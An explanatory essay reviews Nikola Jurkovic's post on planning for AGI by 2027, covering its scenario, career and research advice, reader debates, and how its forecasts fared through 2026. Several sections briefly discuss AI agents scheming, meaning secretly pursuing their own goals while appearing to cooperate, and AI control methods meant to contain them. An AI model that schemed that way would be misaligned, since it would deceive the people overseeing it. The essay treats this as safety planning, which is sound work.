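# Nikola Jurkovic's "Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines" and planning for short timelines

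## What future did the post plan for?

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, by Nikola Jurkovic, is an essay on how people who work on AI safety should plan if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives around the end of 2027. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Jurkovic works at METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems. The essay appeared on 22 December 2024 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites that host much of the debate about AI risk. It contains a scenario for 2025 to 2027, a list of conditions for humanity's survival, and advice on careers and research. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the expected date of AGI to the end of 2029, and in November 2026 moved it back to about the end of 2027. Jurkovic published a sequel with the second change, asking what people can still achieve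 within six to twelve months.

The post appeared only days after OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Jurkovic's own forecast was already short and hardly changed, but he expected some readers to feel disoriented and wrote partly for them. He drew on several small workshops he had led on short timelines, with around 50 participants in all, and on wargames, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments as AI advances. He says the post is mostly his own thinking, and it gives no tally of what the participants believed, so it is best read as one informed person's provisional view.

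Nor does it defend its date. Jurkovic assumes that AGI is as likely as not by the end of 2027 and spends the essay on what would follow. A reader who finds 2027 absurd will meet no argument there to change their mind. The assumption was not eccentric, though. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, made a similar forecast, which the safety research group Redwood Research examined in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

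### The terms

A timeline here is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Forecasters spread their probability over many years and usually quote the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. A median of end 2027 means a 50% chance that it arrives later, possibly much later. People who have studied the question for hundreds of hours still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, the median forecast for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and 40 years for Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch.

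Jurkovic sets a similar but slightly lower bar, defining AGI as an AI system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. The definition excludes physical labour, and because the year is fixed, the bar stays the same as the job market changes.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period of rapid progress from automated AI research to superintelligence. When commenter Vasco Grilo asked when superintelligence would arrive, Jurkovic gave a median date of mid 2029, about a year and a half after AGI. He attributed that date largely to interruptions such as treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. The scenario includes none of these and stops at AGI.

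### From two-hour tasks to AGI

The story opens with AI systems solving about 85% of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, by the end of June 2025. They also score about 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems, beating the 70th-percentile human expert given eight hours. By the end of 2025, AI assistants can competently do most real software tasks that take a person two hours. Staff at the AGI companies (frontier firms trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) turn to the assistant first for small code changes and quick data analyses. It edits several interacting files, mostly without errors.

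A year later, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, handle coding work that would take a person several days. Company staff are badly frightened and expect AI that outperforms humans at 95% of virtual jobs within two years, with superintelligence soon after. In late 2026 the government concludes that national power will depend on AI and locks down the AGI companies with oversight close to nationalisation. Development continues at much the same speed because other nuclear-armed states are racing too.

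From the start of 2027, AI agents make up most of each company's workforce when workers are weighted by the quality of their work. Leaders now mainly decide how to divide millions of agents among areas such as AI research, safety, commercial products, military uses, cyber operations and policy work. Human employees give second opinions to groups of agents that get stuck. AGI exists by the end of the year, and Jurkovic ends the scenario there for brevity.

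The biggest jump in capability comes around the turn of 2027, when agents go within months from multi-day coding tasks to doing most of the work of an AI company. Jurkovic dates this change but doesn't explain how it would happen. It needs an argument, because deciding which experiments are worth running is a different skill from coding for several days. The date of the lockdown also varies by about a year, which is a large difference for anyone planning for it. The scenario places it in late 2026, a year before AGI, but elsewhere in the essay Jurkovic expects the government to nationalise or oversee the companies "starting around AGI".

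### Before and after automation

Jurkovic divides the timeline into two eras at the end of 2026. In the pre-automation era, 2025 and 2026, humans still do most of the work. The important factors are where talented people go and the commercial and regulatory pressures on AI companies and their suppliers. Jurkovic argues that humanity's main priority in those two years should be to find safe ways to delegate research to AI agents very quickly. Jurkovic calls control of these early agents the main reason to do any safety research, since the agents will continue that research.

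Jurkovic also wants methods for recognizing when delegation is unsafe, by judging whether existing precautions would stop large numbers of agents from scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate). A company that cannot make an adequate safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use) needs a way to pause and to persuade its rivals to pause as well. Jurkovic expects that to get harder as the race intensifies.

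In the post-automation era, from 2027 onward, AI systems do most of the work, while humans make the high-level decisions and deal with the outside world. By the end of 2028, humans can no longer contribute to technical research. That date fits a later remark in the essay about a possible "centaur" period of around a year after AGI, when humans and AI working together still outperform AI alone.

The important questions change because the scarce resource shifts from researchers to computing power. While people do the research, a safety team grows by hiring, and one more good researcher is a real gain. Once agents do it, a team grows when the company gives it more compute to run agents and experiments, so a single management decision can matter more than years of recruitment. Jurkovic contrasts a company that gives 0.1% of its compute to safety with one that gives 25%. If each company ran a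 million agents that all used the same amount of compute, the first would have 1,000 working on safety and the second would have 250,000.

Jurkovic claims only that a larger share of compute might make a large difference. He is right to be cautious, because a larger share can't make up for a bad plan. He also asks how good the agents' broad research plan will be in this era. If the human who first sets the direction is fundamentally confused about AI safety, the attempt may fail even if the agents start out well-meaning. The attempt therefore needs both a large share of compute and a sound plan, and people have to settle much of both before automation begins.

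### Who matters

The same reasoning decides who has influence. Jurkovic lists these players:

- Leaders of the AGI companies, who set each company's broad direction.
- Human safety researchers inside the companies. They do much of the early safety work that the companies actually use, inform the research plans for both eras and oversee the automated researchers.
- Automated safety researchers inside the companies, which do the bulk of the work that counts after automation.
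- Human safety researchers outside the companies. The companies use a small part of their early work, and they can criticise whatever plans are public. They probably become irrelevant after automation, when secrecy for national security widens the gap between public and private knowledge.
- The US government, which puts pressure on the companies and itself feels pressure from other governments, its own agencies, think tanks, eminent scientists and the public.
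- AGI companies that trail the leader. They add competitive pressure and set precedents on safety. Those that neither join the leading project nor sell themselves to it probably lose much of their computing power to seizure before superintelligence.
- Bad actors, who will try to steal or misuse the AI.

Jurkovic notes that "The AI Safety Community" is not on the list. He argues that outsiders without much capital, whether money, connections, ideas or something else, will have little leverage, meaning how much one more person or dollar can change the outcome. Some members of the community are on the list, but only through a job inside a company or research that a company picks up. Membership alone gives them no leverage in this picture, which is why so much of the essay's career advice is about getting close to the people who decide.

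### Do a few companies hold the power?

That picture depends on only a few actors controlling the strongest AI. Open-weight models are the obvious threat to this, because anyone can download one, alter it and run it unobserved. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever has them can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access.

A commenter called Peter raised the point the day after publication. He wrote that models small enough for a laptop were becoming quite capable, and that decentralised training, in which scattered computers share the work, already succeeded for models of 10 billion parameters. Jurkovic guessed that open-weight models would not matter much in the end. He thought the government would make companies withhold the weights once models had capabilities it wanted to keep from bad actors. He also thought that,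 because the cost of training a frontier model was rising exponentially, fewer and fewer actors would pay for one that earned them nothing.

Peter replied that an open frontier model would then need a rich sponsor, perhaps Meta or a very large open-source coalition. It would also need either safeguards that still worked after release or to lag far enough behind the frontier for governments to tolerate it. Jurkovic agreed, and guessed that training AGI would cost between $30 billion and $3 trillion. That range is too wide to settle whether a sponsor could pay for it, since several technology companies could raise the lower sum but almost nobody could raise the higher one. Peter also doubted that the government was moving fast enough, or that it wanted a lockdown that might slow the country down more than it added to its lead.

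On government, events so far support Peter's view. In the summer of 2026, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported that week, in *SCOOP*, that officials had told industry they were considering an extension to open-weight models. The debate continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, pressed lawmakers to preserve access to such models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Jurkovic's prediction was conditional on dangerous capabilities, so the government may still act. But an American rule would not directly bind a Chinese developer, and Chinese companies made both of the open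 models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in mid-2026 as candidates for the strongest in cyber operations.

Those tests support Jurkovic on a different point. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most capable models are consistently closed. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against extending any of these results beyond cyber skills.

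How much open models' half-year lag matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If automated research lets the leader pull far ahead within months, open models will arrive too late to give others a share of the power, and Jurkovic's short list of players will still hold. For misuse, though, half a year is a short delay. Capabilities that only a few companies control in January could be on anyone's server by summer, so Jurkovic's "bad actors" would not have to steal them. Running them could also be cheap. AISI put the cost of a long run on the network test at about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

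### Does automated research make the definition irrelevant?

In a footnote to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic plays down his choice of definition. Once AI automates AI research, he writes, it will meet "basically every definition of AGI" soon after, unless a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe intervenes. He doesn't explain why, but presumably automated researchers would soon build whatever capabilities a stricter definition required. If so, planners can watch for the automation of AI research without having to settle on a definition of AGI.

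After Jurkovic moved his median to the end of 2029, a LessWrong commenter named Martin accepted that date for the remote-work definition of AGI, but not for any stronger one. He wrote that much AI research involves low-level code, which works close to the hardware, and that in his experience the best models still handled it badly. They regularly made mistakes in his physics simulations, in programs with complicated internal structure and in multi-threaded code, which runs several tasks at once. He added that some prominent researchers suspect AGI of this kind needs a different architecture. If "research" meant only high-level prototyping and applied machine learning, he agreed with Jurkovic completely.

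Part of Martin's objection does not affect Jurkovic's argument that automated research leads to AGI. If models cannot write the low-level code that research requires, then research is not yet automated, and AGI would arrive later, but the argument would still hold. Martin does expose a gap between Jurkovic's definition of AGI and his scenario, though. A system that could do 95% of the remote work of 2022 would count as AGI, but if it failed at the part AI research depends on, it might not lead to a takeoff.

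His evidence is now more out of date than his argument. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in 2026, describes success on software projects far beyond the ones his models failed at. The "easy-to-verify" condition still matters, because faults in multi-threaded code may appear only in some runs and are hard to catch by testing, and the value of a research direction is even harder to check.

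Other forecasters treat automated coding as a separate milestone. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "Automated Coder" exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it had just moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, still later than the date for AGI in Jurkovic's scenario. A company could reach that milestone while humans still chose the experiments, so anyone who treated it as the end of the pre-automation era would give up on human research too early.

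## What did it tell people to do, and do its reasons hold?

Jurkovic's advice starts from four things he thought humanity needed to survive AGI but lacked in December 2024. He didn't claim the list was complete.

### What had to be ready

The first item on the list is a plan for takeoff, especially for handing research over to AI agents. Nikola Jurkovic complained that no AGI company had published a default plan for which research areas its agents would work on. He also wanted firm commitments of computing power. The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as models become more capable, were unclear about security levels 4 and 5. These are the top two levels on a scale from the think tank RAND and concern defence against states. This vagueness would let a company cut corners during takeoff. The science of safe delegation was also very underdeveloped.

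A related gap remained in September 2026. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) at Anthropic, as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger was talking about a harder problem than Jurkovic's. A company might have a sound plan for handing research to early agents and count on them to work out the rest, but success would then depend entirely on the handover.

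Jurkovic's next requirement is security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. A thief could misuse the model, and a less careful group could use it to build something more advanced. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, considers the leading companies' security woefully inadequate. Christiano adds that theft would make it harder to stop development. If a company halted because it found its own system too dangerous, whoever had stolen the weights could carry on.

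AGI could upset the military balance and perhaps give one country a decisive advantage. Jurkovic put the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years at around 15%. Spread evenly, that would be about 1.6% a year, but he expected most of the danger to come during takeoff. He pointed to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Berlin Blockade as cases where a shift in power brought nuclear threats. These cases show that the danger is real, but not whether 15% is a better estimate than 5% or 30%. As a possible solution, one commenter suggested that a country losing the race could threaten a nuclear strike on anyone who kept building superintelligence. Another replied that a rival might call the bluff and continue in secret, because it would expect many more warnings before any missile. Jurkovic thought civilisation would probably recover from a nuclear war. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction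 much higher, at about two thirds.

The last requirement is to nationalise the companies well. Jurkovic wanted the government to act before AGI, because a takeover afterwards would cause confusion when research was moving fastest. He expected a burst of political will in 2025 or 2026 and wanted experts to have plans ready for it. Officials would need to know those experts already, or they would appoint the wrong people. The new project would also have to keep the companies' safety staff.

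All four of those conditions are about competence, so a nationalised project could meet every one and still serve only a handful of people. A commenter asked how anyone could make sure that good people would end up in control of the project, and quoted a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, against trying to create such a project at all. Another commenter answered that national security officials would take some form of control anyway once they understood AGI, so staying silent would not prevent it. That is a fair argument for preparing, but it doesn't address how to make sure good people end up in control.

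### The advice

Jurkovic calls his recommendations "robustly good actions". In brief, they are:

- Join one of the few places that will have leverage. Decide who you want to hire you and work out what you still lack. Government oversight will probably bring security clearances, so avoid drugs, debt, shady people and unnecessary foreign contacts.
- Help inform the important players. Many of them will want advice from people who have visibly thought a lot about AGI, and the test is whether they would think to call you first.
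- Have an actual plan, with goals for the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027.
- Work only on what has to happen before AGI, since AGI can do the rest.
- Skip intermediate steps. If you plan to do one thing so that you can do another later, try the later thing now.
- Invest with AGI in mind. Some investments depend on it much more than others, and money could pay for sudden opportunities during takeoff.
- Build resilience and look after your health. Jurkovic added the part on resilience after a reader's comment. He suggests imagining several futures in advance, so that events cause less panic. He also warns against working unhealthy hours, because people will need good judgment deep into takeoff.

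Some of this advice needs little defence. Someone who makes a yearly plan and sleeps enough loses almost nothing if AGI comes late. The advice to skip steps is also easy to test. Jurkovic's example is someone who plans to spend a year at an unimportant machine learning company to earn the credentials for a job at an AGI company. That year is a third of a three-year timeline, while a direct application that fails takes a few weeks at most. But skipping steps conflicts somewhat with the advice to inform important players, because officials can't easily judge who understands AGI and rely partly on credentials.

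The advice also creates a problem for teachers and organisers, because their work has its effect through other people's careers. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), which links to Jurkovic's post, assumes that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of remote jobs, so groups have limited time to recruit. It advises organisers to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could do useful work within two or three years, and to steer some of the others towards governance. It also says that people who do good research themselves should not give it up to run a group, and it recommends careful succession planning, partly because timelines could turn out longer.

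A commenter objected that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, so undergraduates may be the better choice. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, about a group at the University of Chicago, offers a different defence of beginners. A first research project there can bring a student about a year closer to a job in AI safety, but the whole path still takes three years or more, which is too slow if AGI comes early. The organiser accepts this because student groups have much more influence if AGI is over five years away, but admits to being biased, having always thought short timelines less likely than most organisers do.

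### Multiplying importance by the chance of adoption

Jurkovic tells researchers outside AI companies to multiply the importance of their research direction by the probability that a company will use the results. A quick test is whether the company's staff would share the work on their internal Slack.

The chance of adoption can change which project scores higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ambitious project has an importance of 10 but only a 5% chance of adoption, so it scores 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. A modest project with an importance of 3 and a 40% chance scores 3 × 0.40 = 1.2. The ambitious project would need a 12% chance of adoption to match that.

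The rule doesn't account for whether somebody else would do the work anyway. This omission is serious because companies are often already doing the work they most want. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the company would produce the modest result by itself. The outsider then adds only a fifth of 1.2, or 0.24. If nobody else would attempt the ambitious project, it still scores 0.5, which is now the higher score.

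Adoption is also hard to predict. Chughtai (2025), in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, observes that most promising research programmes in AI safety began outside the frontier companies, which adopted them once they had shown some promise. Redwood Research pioneered his latest example, AI control, meaning methods for using AI systems safely even if they are scheming. An early estimate of its chances of adoption might well have been low.

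Some outside work matters even if no company adopts it. Chughtai mentions outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which can tell the public that a company was wrong to release a model. The company's own staff would find that much harder. Jurkovic's rule works for comparing two technical methods meant for use inside a company, but it can't be used to assess work meant to put pressure on a company.

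### Which work can wait?

Jurkovic's claim that AGI can do the rest drew objections too. One commenter thought it could fail if takeoff is gradual or if there are many different AGIs. Another agreed with the general direction but warned that acting on it takes high confidence and very good timing. Jurkovic says people should discount projects that are useful only under long timelines, but he doesn't say to abandon them.

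In *You should delay engineering-heavy research in light of R&D automation*, Daniel Paleka (2025) turned the idea into a method for choosing research projects. He quotes Jurkovic's claim but argues that AI's growing skill at coding is reason enough to postpone some work, regardless of when AGI arrives. He borrows the argument that a space probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 may arrive after one that leaves in 2040 with a better engine.

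Paleka suggests assuming that the coding time for a project halves every year. A project that needs 12 months of engineering today would then need three months if started in two years. Waiting would delay the result from month 12 to month 27, but it would free nine months of a researcher's time for something more urgent. Paleka therefore writes that before starting a large project, researchers should explain why it has to happen this year.

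He tried the test on five papers he had contributed to in 2024. He judged three well timed, including one that exposed a security weakness in commercial language models and one that other researchers soon built on. He thought the other two came too early. One reported a hacking competition on models that were soon out of date. The other was a 56-page paper on checking AI forecasters for consistency, written before good ones existed, and he thought a quick 15-page version might have been enough. The exercise is honest, but one author's judgment of five of his own papers is weak evidence for a general rule.

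This is compatible with Jurkovic's advice to skip steps, though the two may seem opposed. Paleka would still do some things immediately, including finding security flaws, removing obstacles for other researchers and showing policymakers what current systems do. Work that has to persuade people also needs an early start, because ideas take time to spread. The main danger is waiting too long. Under a three-year timeline, a two-year delay leaves one year for everything that must be finished before handover, and a commenter worried that researchers holding back for a final sprint might miss its start.

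### Can one person still change anything?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Jurkovic why he felt he had any agency. The commenter argued that if AGI was so close, the outcome was surely already settled. Even if it wasn't, one person might shift the odds by 0.1% at most, which seemed meaningless to the commenter when the outcome was either extinction or survival.

Jurkovic replied that nothing was settled. Many research areas could use more people, policy work could absorb a lot more, and public advocacy had barely begun. He admitted that a near date might make the problem harder, but said it also makes the problem more neglected, because each new person adds a larger share of the total effort. He also said that the stakes of extinction make a small shift more valuable, and that working on AI safety saves thousands of living people in expectation.

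Jurkovic's arithmetic on lives is easy to check. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save eight million, so a shift of that size would matter.

The neglectedness argument is weaker than it looks, because a short timeline also gives a newcomer less time to contribute. If the field stayed at 1,000 people, someone who joined now would do 0.1% of the work whether AGI came in three years or twenty. The share differs only if the field grows. Suppose it starts at 1,000 people and adds 1,000 every year (invented numbers again). The newcomer does three of 6,000 person-years of work over three years, or 0.05%, but only 20 of 210,000 over twenty, or about 0.01%.

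Making up a larger share of the effort doesn't necessarily give someone more influence. Jurkovic had also written that outsiders without much capital would have little leverage, which is in tension with his defence that every additional person counts. That defence is a good answer to someone who thinks nothing can be done, but it doesn't show that most people are in a position to help.

### Invest the money or give it away?

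The advice on investing started a long discussion on LessWrong. One reader recommended buying as many call options on the chipmaker Nvidia as one could afford to lose. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. It costs little and can return many times the stake, but is worth nothing if the share price stays below the fixed price.

Another reader preferred options on a fund that tracks the American stock market. The fund then stood at $582, and an option to buy it at $855 until January 2027 cost $1.80. If the fund rose by 50% to $873, the option would be worth $18, ten times its price. But if the fund had risen by only 46% when the option expired, the option would be worthless, so an investor who was right about AI but a few months early could lose the whole stake.

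A third reader objected to the whole idea, arguing that money given to groups that try to slow AI down, such as PauseAI, would do more good per dollar than Nvidia shares, even for a purely selfish donor. A PauseAI volunteer added that the group had almost no paid staff and hardly any advertising budget. *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay urging people to stop debating dates, gives another argument for such groups: a request to pause makes sense whether AI moves faster or slower than expected.

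A reader disagreed, saying that investing first to donate more later was a valid choice if the donor made sure to follow through. The reader estimated that sums below $10 million would have almost no effect on the speed of AI development. When someone asked what to do with $5 million, Jurkovic had no firm view. He said that small donors could fund things large funders avoid, and that chances to give might disappear after superintelligence.

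Whether to give now or invest and give later depends on how quickly good opportunities disappear. If an investment triples by 2027, waiting is better only if a dollar given then does more than a third as much good as a dollar given now. That is plausible for money spent on an emergency during takeoff, but much less so for a campaign to slow AI, which needs years to recruit supporters and has to succeed before takeoff begins.

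### Should safety-minded people join AGI companies?

Two weeks after Jurkovic's post, Chughtai set out the arguments for and against joining a frontier company, just before starting a job on the safety team of one. One reason to join is that outside research helps only if people at the right company read it, like it and change what they are doing, and short timelines leave less time for that. An employee can influence the company much more directly, and also has better models and more computing power.

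Against joining, Chughtai noted that far more people want these jobs than the companies can hire, so the next candidate might do nearly as well. New employees tend to drift towards their colleagues' views, and company shares give them a financial reason to do so. The company may also use their work as publicity. Changing a company from within is not easy either. In spring 2024, many of OpenAI's safety staff, some very senior, left after losing confidence in its leaders.

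A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the queue of applicants. They argued that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, someone who cares less about safety will take it, and the first person may find no funding to work elsewhere. The commenter granted that new staff will absorb the company's views, but said they will also pull the company a little towards their own. A reader of Jurkovic's post worried that, because they interviewed much better than they worked, they might keep out someone more useful by getting hired.

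The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, calls the decision complicated and says it depends on the role, the company and the person. Some prominent people did take jobs at these companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, after years of research on AI risk at a major funder.

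The argument became much sharper in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Researchers had quit with such warnings before, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked researchers who put safety first to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. He was also recruiting for his own non-profit, LawZero, which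 is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

Bengio and Jurkovic disagree about where people can have the most influence, and Coxon's resignation is some evidence for each view. According to Antonin, it drew more than 115 million views and led lawmakers to call for regulation. That is far more than a junior researcher could expect to achieve by staying at Anthropic. But people listened because Coxon had worked there. A resignation also works only once, and public attention does not by itself slow a company down.

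Working for an outside assessor is an option between staying at an AI company and protesting. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned and was about to join METR, where Jurkovic works. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less careful people will take their place if their companies stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton doubts that politicians will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and wants independent assessors to make it visible. This fits the advice to join "the few places that will have leverage", which never meant only AGI companies. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives outside assessors a larger role than Jurkovic did in 2024, when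 he expected outside researchers to become irrelevant once automation began.

Advice that suits one person can also go wrong when a whole field follows it. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that AI safety needs both people who work with the companies and people who press them from outside, but that money and status pull too many towards the companies. Douglas has heard of people who apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a company job, and thinks junior researchers are too cautious about criticising the companies. Jurkovic's advice adds to the pull towards the companies. It is most convincing for people who would oversee the automated researchers, since nobody can do that job from outside. Bengio's argument is stronger than Jurkovic's for researchers who could do much the same work elsewhere, or whose work mainly helps ship the next model.

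## Did its forecasts hold, and is it sound to plan around one date?

Jurkovic's scenario includes dated predictions for 2025 and 2026, so readers can now check most of it. The first two predictions, for the end of June 2025, are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

### Benchmarks and task lengths

SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a description of a bug or missing feature. The model passes if its revised code passes the project's tests. Jurkovic expected a score of around 85%, which was somewhat too high. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) gives 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, which came out that May, and 80.2% when the model made several attempts and a scoring model picked the best. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that November.

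METR's RE-Bench contains open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a strong expert solution. Jurkovic forecast 1.1, slightly better than that. He does not list RE-Bench among his later misses, but he also gives no actual score, so this forecast is harder to grade.

METR's time horizons are the best evidence on the predictions about task length. METR measures or estimates how long a set of software tasks takes human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Jurkovic had predicted that assistants would competently do most two-hour tasks by then, and on METR's tasks they did.

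But his forecast was about "real-world" tasks, and the evidence on those is less clear. In a METR trial using data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer when they used AI tools. METR started a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they were. Their refusal also suggests that many developers had come to depend on the tools.

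Jurkovic predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would handle coding tasks that take a person several days. This looks right for work that is easy to check. METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that agents' time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she expected more than 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

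METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November, with Jurkovic as a co-author. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some of the work but were weaker where it called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

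These failures are directly relevant to the jump the scenario places around the turn of 2027, when AI goes from multi-day coding to doing most of the work of an AI company.

The forecast of a government lockdown was the clearest miss, and much less accurate than the capability forecasts. In early December 2026, with less than a month left for it to come true, the United States had not come close to nationalising its AI companies, and the White House's framework for testing models was voluntary. Some of Jurkovic's advice depends on the lockdown, especially preparing for security clearances and having nationalisation plans ready by 2025 or 2026. A plan someone spent those two years on may still be used.

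### "A bit too bullish" or "Pretty well!"?

In the February 2026 edit to the post, Jurkovic called his predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish" and said the developments he predicted had affected AI progress and adoption less than he expected. In LessWrong's annual review, where users look back at older posts, he asked how the predictions had held up and answered "Pretty well!"

Jurkovic thought he had overestimated public attention and scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He had also slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench and on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. He believed that AI had reached all the levels he predicted in the "preparedness categories", presumably the danger ratings OpenAI gives its models. The errors were mostly small, but all those he listed were overestimates.

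Most forecasters erred the other way, underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Jurkovic's record looks good by comparison, but one year of good benchmark forecasts only modestly supports a date for AGI. He warned in 2024 that even if his benchmark predictions came true, this would not be strong evidence for three-year timelines.

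### From 2027 to 2029 and back

Jurkovic moved his median later than the end of 2027, then back to about that date. When a commenter asked in November 2025 whether it was still 2027, he replied that it was "closer to 2030 now". In the February 2026 edit, he put it at the end of 2029. On 17 November 2026, he returned it to around the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

The first move was understandable. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. But Jurkovic's edit came in the same month as Opus 4.6, and other forecasters soon moved in the opposite direction. By April the AI Futures Project had shortened its forecasts,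 partly because Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

Jurkovic named one main reason for moving back, a report by his own employer.

### The METR report on Anthropic

The report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

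METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

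The result depends a lot on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate.

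METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

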